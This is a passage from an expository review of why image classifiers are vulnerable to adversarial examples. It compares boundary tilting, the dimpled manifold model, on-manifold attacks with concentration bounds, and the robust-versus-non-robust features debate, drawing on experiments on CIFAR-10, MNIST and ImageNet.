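Another of their experiments may explain why networks use such directions at all. They built data that a network could separate in two ways. Along one direction, the classes alternated in widely spaced stripes, which allow a boundary far from the data but require it to fold back and forth. Along another, the classes were separated by a small constant offset, so a single flat boundary could divide them. When the offset was below 0.2, the networks relied almost entirely on the stripes. At about 0.5, they switched abruptly to the offset, although the stripes would have allowed a margin about ten times larger. All the networks reached 100% test accuracy, so overfitting was not the cause.

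Shamir and colleagues assumed that a close, gently bent boundary is easier to learn than a distant, winding one, and in this experiment training did favour the close boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conjectured that training tends to connect examples of the same class by straight paths where possible, but they did not rule out other causes of the sudden switch.

The switch also shows that moving the training data slightly can change the boundary drastically. They think this explains how adversarial training works. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations used in adversarial training consisted almost entirely of low frequencies, yet the margin increased most at high frequencies. Deepening the existing dimples by the size of the perturbation would not have this effect. The small changes seem to make some features unreliable, so the network stops using them.

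Changing a few training examples can also affect the decision boundary locally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions, kept the correct labels, and continued training an existing network. Its test accuracy stayed at 90%. The boundary moved far away from those 100 images in the directions of their original perturbations, but changed much less around 1,000 unmodified images. This shows that a network can reshape its boundary around individual training examples, as dimpling requires, but not whether ordinary training does so.

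## Adversarial examples that stay on the data manifold

Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold model cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because both trace them to directions in which the data hardly vary, and some adversarial examples lie exactly on the data manifold. The clearest case is in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which used artificial data on a manifold with a simple formula. The network made almost no errors, yet nearly every data point had a misclassified point close by on the manifold. Image classifiers also make errors on the manifold, but these usually require larger changes to the image than errors off it.

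### Two concentric spheres

The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 1.3. A point's class is the sphere it lies on. Each sphere is 499-dimensional, so the codimension is only 1, as *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) also notes. The only off-manifold direction is straight toward or away from the centre.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it classified 20 million new points without an error. They then ran a PGD attack that rescaled the point to its original length after each step, which kept it on its sphere and therefore in its true class. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors an average distance of 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

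A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. Its boundary is always an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z values are the input's coordinates after a rotation. It separates the spheres perfectly only if every α is between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. With unlimited training data, the network learned such a boundary. With a million training points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of its 500 coefficients were outside this range. A random point spreads its length over all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too high and too low largely cancel. An attacker instead shifts the point's length toward directions whose coefficients are wrong in the same way.

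When Gilmer and colleagues started the simpler network with correct coefficients and trained it further, adversarial examples still appeared within 1,000 steps. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from the distances between data points. Copying the label of the nearest training point fails because points on the outer sphere are usually closer to the inner sphere's points than to each other.

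### Why rare errors are close on a high-dimensional sphere

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier that gets a share p of the inner sphere right, where p is at least one half, has an average distance to the nearest error of at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n.

Here n is the number of coordinates, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For p = 99%, it is 2.33. The bound follows from concentration of measure, the tendency of almost all of a high-dimensional sphere to lie near any set that covers a reasonable share of it:

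1. To keep errors as far as possible from everything else, one should gather them into a single round cap at a pole. This is a known theorem about spheres.
2. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√n. For large n, its distribution is close to normal.
3. A cap that contains 1% of the sphere therefore starts at a height of 2.33/√n above the equator. For n = 500, this is 0.104.
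4. A random point has a typical height of only 1/√500, or 0.045, above or below the equator. On average it is about 0.1 from the cap.

On a unit sphere in three dimensions, the cap covering the top 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, and a point on the equator is 1.27 away from the cap. In 500 dimensions, a cap covering the same share of the surface extends almost to the equator.

Increasing robustness therefore requires a very large reduction in the error rate. Doubling the distance from 0.104 would require doubling Φ⁻¹(p), which means reducing the error rate from 1% to about two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could estimate the error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. On this dataset, the networks' vulnerability is therefore what one would expect from their error rates, without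 any special flaw in their boundaries. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the bound to other data distributions.

The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. The simpler network, trained with unlimited data, had no adversarial examples on the spheres. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe the spheres as having adversarial examples even for an optimal classifier, which is therefore wrong for on-sphere examples.

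The bound depends on the manifold's own dimension. If the two spheres were ordinary spheres in a 500-dimensional space, a cap covering 1% of the surface would still be 1.27 from the equator, and adding more coordinates would not bring on-manifold errors any closer. Experiments in fewer dimensions are consistent with this. At 100 dimensions the average distance to an error was about 0.7, and in tests with 10 to 90 dimensions the attack found no errors, though some may still exist.

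### Bounds for images from a generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived a similar bound for more realistic data. They assumed that a generator turns a code of d random, normally distributed numbers into an image, and that changing the code by some distance changes the image by at most L times as much. If no class covers more than half of the images, then the share of images whose label changes within an on-manifold distance η is at least

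1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)² / 2).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If a typical image has length √d, the perturbation is 2L/√d of that length. With L = 1, that is 20% for a code of 100 numbers (d = 100) and 2% for a code of 10,000.

Unlike the theorem about spheres, this one also applies to a perfect classifier, because it counts any change of label, including a correct one. If the classifier is perfect, the bound implies that most images are close to images that belong to another class. Fawzi and colleagues point out that small perturbations would then fool people too. They conclude that if human vision is robust, a smooth generator with a very long code cannot be a correct model of natural images.

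They also proved that on-manifold robustness can be turned into general robustness. They started with a classifier whose label for an image x does not change within an on-manifold distance r, and modified it to replace every input with the nearest image on the manifold before classifying it. If an attacker moves x by a distance t in any direction, the nearest manifold image is at most t from the attacked input, and so at most 2t from x. The label cannot change unless 2t is at least r, so the modified classifier withstands every perturbation shorter than r/2. In principle, this would remove most of the off-manifold vulnerability, but it requires an exact model of the manifold.

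For CIFAR-10, they used a generator with 100-number codes and measured how far a quarter of its images are from a change of label. The figures are percentages of the image's length:

| Classifier | On-manifold distance | Unrestricted distance |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical maximum | 10% | 10% |
| VGG | 0.48% | 0.023% |
| Wide ResNet | 0.59% | 0.020% |
| Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 0.83% | 0.20% |

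All three networks are far below the maximum, so the bound does not explain how vulnerable they are. For the normally trained networks, the on-manifold distance is 21 to 30 times the unrestricted one, whereas a random 100-dimensional subspace would give a factor of about 5.5. This is weak evidence that the networks are extra sensitive in off-manifold directions. The unrestricted distances are about a hundred times shorter than the 2% to 3% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found for photographs, so generated images may be unusually easy to attack. The search through codes may also have missed closer on-manifold adversarial examples. On house numbers from SVHN, the ratio was only 2 to 9.

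The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues also treats all classes as neighbours in one space of codes. In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) replaced the single generator with one per class, so that the classes can lie on separate manifolds. Their bound also depends on the error rate. For example, if the classifier misclassifies 5% of images and the attacker can move an image by a distance L, robust accuracy cannot exceed about 75%. They too found a large gap between the theoretical limit and the robust accuracy of the best robust networks.

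### Does this apply to tens of dimensions?

Most estimates of the intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10 are in the tens. We can use the formula for spheres to see what that would imply, with the sphere's radius standing in for an image's length. The table gives the largest possible average distance to an error, as a share of the radius:

| Intrinsic dimension | 5% error rate | 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
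| 30 | 30% | 55% |
| 100 | 16% | 31% |
| 500 | 7% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 3% | 6% |

With 30 dimensions and a 5% error rate, errors could be as far away as 30% of the image's length, about ten times the distance at which attacks succeed on photographs. For concentration to force errors as close as 3%, the manifold would need about 3,000 dimensions, nearly as many as a CIFAR-10 image has coordinates. This comparison is rough because image manifolds are not spheres, but it suggests that concentration on the manifold does not explain why real perturbations are so small.

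Real images are also much more stretched out than a sphere, so errors can lie further away. Gilmer and colleagues showed this on MNIST by considering a classifier that is wrong exactly in the region containing the 1% of digits furthest along the direction of greatest variance. Its average distance to an error would be 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate, the distance was 1.3. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, it was about 5.0, with an error rate of 1.4%. The distance can therefore increase a great deal without a lower error rate.

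Another region, marked off along a direction of low variance, contained only 0.01% of the digits, yet the average digit was 0.084 away from it. This is the geometry of boundary tilting, and it produces errors much closer to the data than concentration requires.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from real images instead of generated ones. With a better search method, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found that concentration would allow a robust accuracy above 93% on CIFAR-10 when each colour value may change by up to 8/255. Ordinary networks score zero under attacks of this size. The paper does not show how to build a network that reaches 93%, but it is good evidence that concentration is not the main obstacle to robustness.

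Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for larger images. They estimated the volume that each class occupies as e^(−λn), where n is the number of coordinates. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96. With these values, theorems that assume data spread fairly evenly over all possible images give a lower bound on attack success that is below zero, so they guarantee nothing. The volume estimates are rough because most of the images were altered copies of a few hundred originals per class. Still, attacks became easier at higher resolution even though the classes took up less of the space, so these theorems cannot explain the trend. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classifiers are impossible.

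### Searching a manifold of letters and clothes

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for on-manifold adversarial examples in images. They knew the manifold of one dataset exactly because they had created its images by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. For handwritten characters (EMNIST), clothes (Fashion-MNIST) and faces (CelebA), they trained a separate generator for each class to approximate the manifold.

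They first checked where ordinary adversarial examples lie by finding the closest image on the manifold to each one. For the letters, this was almost always the original image, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. They found the same for the handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold using 50 similar images. But random noise would also be nearly perpendicular to the manifold, because the letters have only six continuous controls and 784 coordinates.

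To find on-manifold examples, they converted an image to its code, changed each number in the code by up to a fixed amount to raise the classifier's loss, and converted the result back into an image. This attack was much harder to carry out than an ordinary one. It also usually changed the pixels more, but the changes had a recognisable meaning, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

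Stutz and colleagues argued that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, since they are images that could occur in the test set. They trained networks on 250 to 40,000 images and found that with more training data, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, while ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. The relationship was clear for letters and handwritten characters and weaker for clothes, where the generator was less accurate.

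This fits the results on the spheres, where errors were farther away when there were fewer of them. However, test error on the spheres can be too low to measure while an attack still finds errors near almost every point. The two results agree only if "generalisation error" includes errors too rare for any practical test set to reveal. Image classifiers can be more resistant to on-manifold attacks, which rarely fooled the network of Kindermans and Staats.

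#### Training on on-manifold examples

If on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, training on them should improve ordinary accuracy. Stutz and colleagues tested this by replacing the pixel attack in adversarial training with their attack on the codes. Test error on the letters fell considerably, especially with few training images, and a learned generator worked almost as well as the exact one. The benefit was smaller for handwritten characters and faded for clothes and faces, where the generators were poorer. Restricting the attack to shifts, rotations and similar transformations restored the benefit for clothes and worked better than applying such transformations at random.

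On-manifold training did not make the networks more robust to ordinary attacks. Ordinary adversarial training did, but it needed 1.5 to 2 times as many images to reach the same accuracy on the letters. Stutz and colleagues attributed the need for extra images to its off-manifold examples, which force the network to learn about noise patterns as well as letters. Their results suggest that on-manifold and off-manifold errors are largely separate problems with different remedies.

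### When the true label changes too

Moving far enough along the manifold turns an image of a 5 into a real 6. A classifier that then labels it "6" is correct, so the image is not an adversarial example in the usual sense, which requires that a person's answer stay the same. Limiting the pixel change does not guarantee this, because a small change along the manifold can affect a person's answer more than a larger change off it.

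Stutz and colleagues therefore required the original class to remain the most probable one for the changed image, and enforced this with a separate generator for each class. When they used one generator for all classes, the attack often moved images into another class, even though the limit on changes to the code was a third as large. Training on those examples slightly reduced accuracy because many of the labels were wrong.

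Stutz and colleagues used the same definition to dispute a proof by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness conflict on certain artificial data. In that proof, the attacker can shift a feature from one class's typical value to the other's. Under Stutz and colleagues' definition, the shifted point belongs to the second class, so a classifier that changes its prediction is correct.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues distinguish three definitions of an adversarial example. They require the classifier's answer on the changed input to differ from its answer on the original input, from the true label of the changed input, or from the true label of the original input, respectively. The definitions nearly always agree for tiny pixel changes and an accurate classifier, but they can differ for changes along the manifold. The bound of Fawzi and colleagues uses the first definition, so for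 a perfect classifier, every on-manifold example it guarantees has a different true label from the original. If we count only changes that preserve the true label, a perfect classifier has no on-manifold adversarial examples. This problem does not arise for the spheres, because the true label depends only on a point's distance from the origin, which the attack keeps fixed.

A classifier can also make the opposite mistake and keep its answer when the true label changes. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers a classifier for the spheres that ignores some of the coordinates. An attacker can move a point to the other sphere by changing only those coordinates, and the classifier will still give the label of the original sphere.

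### Stronger generators

Recent attacks use diffusion models, which produce far more realistic images than the generators available to Stutz and colleagues. *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025) describes several such attacks, including one that repeatedly purifies the image during the attack to keep it close to natural images. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that directly changes the compressed image code used by a pretrained diffusion system, and reports that the resulting examples transfer well between classifiers.

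People may not accept an image as real even if a realistic generator produced it. *SCOOTER* (2025) tested this with human judges. The researchers had expected three diffusion-based attacks to outperform attacks that alter an image's colours, but called this expectation naive.

Staying strictly on the manifold also limits the attacker. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that a generator whose codes have k numbers offers at most k dimensions to search. Its own attack adds the difference between two generated images to the original, which gives up to 2k dimensions but generally leaves the manifold. An on-manifold attack may therefore fail because its search is poor, even when the boundary is close. Huang's (2026) general theory, in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, separates the question of how many data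 points lie within a given distance of the boundary from the question of whether a particular attack can reach it.

Detectors of AI-generated images provide the clearest recent parallel to on-manifold adversarial training. The attack in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) changes a diffusion model's random starting noise, then runs the whole model to generate an image. Training a detector on these images improved its performance on other generators' images much more than training on pixel attacks did. In this task, the attack also cannot change the correct label, because every image the model produces is AI-generated, whatever it shows.

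The best generators for ordinary photographs still pose a problem because their codes are so long that an attack on the code can produce nearly any small pixel change.

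## The competing explanation by predictive features

Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold model explain adversarial examples by the position of the decision boundary, whereas *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) explains them by what the network has learned. According to this paper, natural images contain faint patterns that predict the label, networks use these patterns because they lower the training loss, and a small perturbation can reverse them. The main evidence is that a network trained only on adversarial examples with seemingly wrong labels can still classify ordinary images. This explanation overlaps with the geometric ones wherever a direction of low variance also helps to predict the label. The explanations differ over directions without label information. Researchers have found some adversarial examples that use directions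 with label information and others that use directions without it.

### Robust and non-robust features

For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled so that it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful if it correlates with the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0.

It is γ-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation δ that the size limit allows for each image:

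E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature has an average correlation with the label of at least ρ, where ρ is clearly above zero, but an attacker can make that correlation negative by perturbing the inputs.

Suppose images have two features, which vary in independent directions. For the first feature, the class means are +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 1. For the second, the means are +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Both features have a usefulness of 0.71. A perturbation of length 0.05 lowers this to 0.67 for the first feature and to −2.8 for the second, so only the first is robust.

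Ilyas and colleagues analysed data of this kind, with each class normally distributed around its mean. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 100 here. Adversarial training has the same effect as replacing each variance σ² by

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ falls as the size limit grows. They proved this for small limits and a slightly simplified attack. With λ = 100, the example gives:

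| Classifier | Weights | Error rate | Distance from class mean to boundary | Deviation angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First direction only | 1 and 0 | 15.9% | 1.00 | 1° |
| Most accurate | 1 and 100 | 7.9% | 0.02 | 89° |
| Adversarially trained | 0.98 and 0.90 | 15.6% | 0.74 | 42° |

The most accurate classifier has a strongly tilted boundary, but it is not overfitted, because the second direction halves the error on new images too. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, its adversarial examples are type 1, a side effect of improving accuracy. Adversarial training removes most of the tilt and nearly all of the accuracy gained from it.

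Two later papers prove similar results for neural networks on artificial data. *Feature Purification* (2020) proves that ordinary training can produce features that generalise well but are not robust, so a shortage of training images is not the cause of the lack of robustness. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that a network under ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust feature when a robust one is also present.

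### Learning from images with the wrong labels

To test whether perturbations contain useful patterns, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network on CIFAR-10. They used a PGD attack to move each training image an L2 distance of at most 0.5 toward a target class, and labelled it with that class. A person would still see the original object and think the label was wrong. The researchers trained a new network on only these images and tested it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

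They chose the targets in two ways. Random targets make the visible content of an image useless for predicting its new label. In the other version, the target was always the next class in the list, so every cat had the label "deer", and a network that learned from the visible content would get the test images wrong. They also ran both versions on a part of ImageNet with nine groups of animals:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | ImageNet animals test accuracy |
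|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would classify 10% or 11% of test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with next-class labels classified 43.7% of test images correctly and assigned only 16.2% to the next class, so it relied more on the perturbations than on the visible objects.

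This result is strong evidence against pure overfitting. If the perturbations had contained only accidental patterns from the first network's training set, the second network would have learned nothing useful for new images, and its accuracy would have been near chance. The networks also reached 55% accuracy with random targets and 44% with next-class targets on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set. But the perturbations may also contain accidental patterns, since the second network needs only some useful ones to succeed.

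Non-robust features may not explain all of this success. With random targets, an attack can slightly strengthen visible features of the target class, and a network could learn from these traces. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that they can account for at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) similarly argues that perturbations contain features people could recognise, and that these partly explain the result. The next-class version is a better test, because learning from the visible object would then lead a network to the wrong answer on test images. When Ilyas and colleagues made the next-class images with an adversarially trained network, whose answers such small perturbations rarely change, a new network trained on them got only 5.8% of test images right and gave the next class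 for 65.5%.

Another objection is that the second network just copies the first, which was already accurate. Eric Wallace explored this possibility, called distillation, in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, so the second cannot be copying the first one's weights. It could copy the first network's features, but this would help on new images only if those features were useful, as they hypothesize.

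Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the patterns to which an adversarially trained network responds. A network trained in the ordinary way on these images reached 85.4% accuracy, and 48.2% under an L2 attack of size 0.25. A network trained on the original images reached 4.5% under the same attack. The data therefore affect robustness even when the training method stays the same. But when Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, they found only 2.0% robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255, against 61.6% for adversarial training. They concluded that the network had built new non-robust features out of the robust ones.

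### The same experiment as movements of the boundary

Shamir and colleagues proposed a geometric interpretation of the relabelled-data experiment, simplified to two classes, cats and guacamole. Let height be the distance above the image manifold, with the first network's cat score rising with height. Its boundary passes ε below the cats and ε above the guacamole. The attack moves each image across the boundary and the same distance beyond it, a total of 2ε. The second network's boundary then clings to these shifted images, and dimpling bends it back by ε:

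| | At a cat image | At a guacamole image |
|---|---|---|
| First network's boundary | −ε | +ε |
| Shifted training image and its new label | −2ε, "guacamole" | +2ε, "cat" |
| Second network's boundary | −ε | +ε |

The two boundaries end up in the same place, so the second network classifies the original images correctly. If the dimples are broad enough to cover new images of the same class, the network should classify those correctly too.

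But the shifted images don't force the boundary into this shape. A flat boundary at height 0 also separates them perfectly, at a distance of 2ε instead of ε. Unmodified test images would then lie on the boundary, and the network would do no better than chance. Training could even push the boundary the wrong way, because every training image that looks like a cat is labeled "guacamole". The control with the adversarially trained network showed that networks learn from the visible content when the perturbations give them little to learn from.

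This problem would go away if real cats lay slightly above height 0 and real guacamole slightly below it, because even the flat boundary would classify new images correctly. Height would then be a useful, non-robust feature, much like the class-dependent offsets that Haldar and colleagues proposed. So the geometric interpretation can explain success on unseen images, but its explanation is most convincing if it includes the main assumption of the feature view.

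The second network's design is less of a problem for this explanation. The shifted images contain the direction that matters, so any network that can learn this direction should succeed. Ordinary transfer is still hard to explain, because a network trained only on natural images has had no training on the first network's direction.

On the feature view, adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn the same predictive patterns, so reversing a pattern fools all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples when trained on ordinary data. Five designs are a small sample, but the correlation matches the feature view's prediction.

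### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no patterns from which a new network can learn. He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more with different starting weights. His attack looks for a perturbation that makes

L(f, x + δ, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, true class)

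as small as possible, where L is the loss, f is the attacked network and the fᵢ are the other ten. The perturbation therefore has to fool f while the other networks still recognise the image. He then measured how often these examples also fooled a newly trained network, and repeated the next-class experiment with them:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Success on attacked network | Transfer to new network | After retraining: correct class | After retraining: next class |
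|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new examples fool the attacked network almost every time but rarely transfer to other networks. A network trained on them learns only to assign the wrong labels to the visible objects.

This is a problem for the geometric interpretation of the relabelled-data experiment. Nakkiran's images also cross the first network's boundary, so if only the distances mattered, the second network should have recovered the correct classes. Shamir and colleagues could reply that his perturbations may point in different directions for different images. But then their explanation depends on why ordinary perturbations do share a direction, which the distances don't explain.

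Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argued has no non-robust features. Its images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a ResNet-18 had trained on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one epoch, so fitting the wrong labels caused the weakness. The dataset is similar to Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, and the result shows that overfitting can make a deep network vulnerable, as it can a linear classifier.

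Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing such bugs would not be enough, because the useful features would remain. They also thought that Nakkiran's result strengthened the link between features and transfer, since the examples that failed to transfer were the ones from which networks could not learn.

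They added that a slight trace of useful features in the perturbations would not explain why their own network had preferred the non-robust features to the visible ones. However, this preference depends on the attack. In Nakkiran's L∞ experiment with ordinary PGD, the retrained network preferred the visible features, choosing the next class more often than the correct one.

### Low variance with and without label information

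Shamir and colleagues regarded the two views as complementary, associating non-robust features with off-manifold directions and robust features with on-manifold ones. Nakkiran instead placed useful features along the manifold and only the accidental part of a perturbation off it. The disagreement is partly about what "off-manifold" means. If a faint pattern differs between cats and guacamole, natural images vary along it, but so little that a rough estimate of the manifold would leave it out.

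The more important question is whether a low-variance direction predicts the label:

| | Direction predicts the label | Direction has no label information |
|---|---|---|
| Likely source of the network's sensitivity | The direction lowers the loss on new images too | Leftover starting weights or overfitting |
| Transfer between networks | Common | Rare |
| New network can learn from relabelled images | Yes | No |
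| Effect of removing the sensitivity on accuracy | Accuracy falls | Little or none |

Boundary tilting covers both columns, since it needs only low variance. The feature view is meant to cover only the left column, but its formal definition is too broad to exclude the right. Take the earlier example of data on a line in the plane and the score x₁ + 20x₂. This score predicts the label perfectly, and a tiny step along x₂ reverses its prediction, so it counts as a useful, non-robust feature even though x₂ carries no information about the class. Nakkiran objected that by this definition every dataset has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged the gap but replied that their experiment excludes such cases, because a new network trained on perturbations along x₂ would learn nothing that helps on real data.

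Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is. For every network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design and different starting weights, and measured how much each perturbation changed the four networks' average prediction. They scaled the measure so that 1 is the typical difference between real images of the two classes. If the score is close to 0, the perturbation exploits a weakness of one particular network, which they call an adversarial bug. On CIFAR-10, the share of successful adversarial examples with a score below 0.1 was:

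| L∞ limit | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The weakest attacks therefore succeed mostly through bugs, while attacks at the usual limit of 8/255 almost always change features that other networks share. The measure relies on networks of the same design learning the same features, so it could misclassify a useful feature as a bug if only one network learned it. But two other tests support the distinction between bugs and features. Networks retrained on deliberately non-transferring examples reached only 11.3% accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with next-class targets, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for networks retrained on ordinary adversarial examples. Small random rotations, crops, flips and colour changes also returned 86% of the non-transferring examples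 to their original class, but only about 5% of the ordinary ones.

Sharpness-aware training looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It removed many of the bugs but did not make the features more robust. The average L2 perturbation needed to change the features was 0.38 with or without sharpness-aware training, and 1.61 after adversarial training. The bugs and the fragile features therefore seem to have at least partly different causes. Leftover starting weights could explain the bugs, but Crawford and colleagues did not test this.

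The two views also disagree about adversarial training. Shamir and colleagues thought it deepens the dimples but leaves the boundary much as it was, whereas in the feature view the network loses accuracy because it stops using some predictive patterns. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, compared standard and adversarial training on five sets of medical images. Adversarial training reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% on tissue images and from 82.9% to 72.6% on retinal scans. These losses fit the feature view, though sharper turns in the boundary could also reduce accuracy. Networks trained only on relabelled adversarial images reached 59.2% on the tissue images, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Faint visible features may account for some of this accuracy, because the relabelled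 images had random targets.

Predictive patterns of this kind may not be useful outside the original task, dataset and training method. When Mouton and colleagues blurred the test images, added noise or altered them in similar ways, the adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary one on four of the five sets, averaging 60.9% on the retinal scans compared with 27.7%. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness in networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image, and concluded that these features are shortcuts for one way of training.

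## The size of the region assigned to each class

Most of the measurements so far involve starting from a natural image and searching for the nearest boundary. Salvatore and colleagues instead asked how much of the whole input space a network assigns to each class. They argued that ordinary networks are easy to fool because the region labelled "cat" extends in nearly all of the space's dimensions, which brings it very close to any picture of anything else. Their experiments suggest that each region is close to most inputs, but their dimension estimates seem to depend mainly on the random noise from which they started sampling.

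### Sampling a class region

They call the set of all inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class its perceptual manifold (PM) for that class:

PM = { x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(class | x) > p₀ }.

Here [0, 1]ᴰ contains every image with D colour values between 0 and 1, p(class | x) is the probability the network gives to the class, and the threshold p₀ is 0.9 for CIFAR-10. The perceptual manifold for "cat" includes cat photographs and any noise pattern that the network labels as a cat with more than 90% confidence.

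To sample this set, they start from an image with colour values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, clip any value that leaves the range to the nearest limit, and stop once the probability passes the threshold. They use up to a million samples per class to estimate the dimension in two ways.

The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal components:

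PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. If the variance is 9 in one direction and 1 in each of nine others, the ratio is 18²/90 = 3.6, although the samples vary in ten directions.

The two-nearest-neighbours estimate (2NN) compares each sample's distances to its closest and second-closest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically about 3.5% further away than the first in 20 dimensions, but only 0.14% further in 500. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their high values, which were still rising at a million samples, as lower bounds.

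### The reported dimensions

| Network and images | Coordinates | PR, natural images | PR, network's region | 2NN, natural images | 2NN, network's region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,000 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 | 21 to 23 | at least 412 |
| CLIP, 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |
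| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | not reported | not reported |

Another version of the paper gives a participation ratio of 3,060 for the standard CIFAR-10 network. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently labels as cats exponentially many images that no person would call cats. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential misalignment.

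CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions, has no fixed classes, so a region was defined as all images whose similarity to a caption, such as "a photo of a cat", is at least 0.6. Natural images reach only about 0.3 for such captions, so the region for this caption leaves out ordinary photographs of cats. The region for a caption of random letters had about the same dimension as the regions for meaningful captions.

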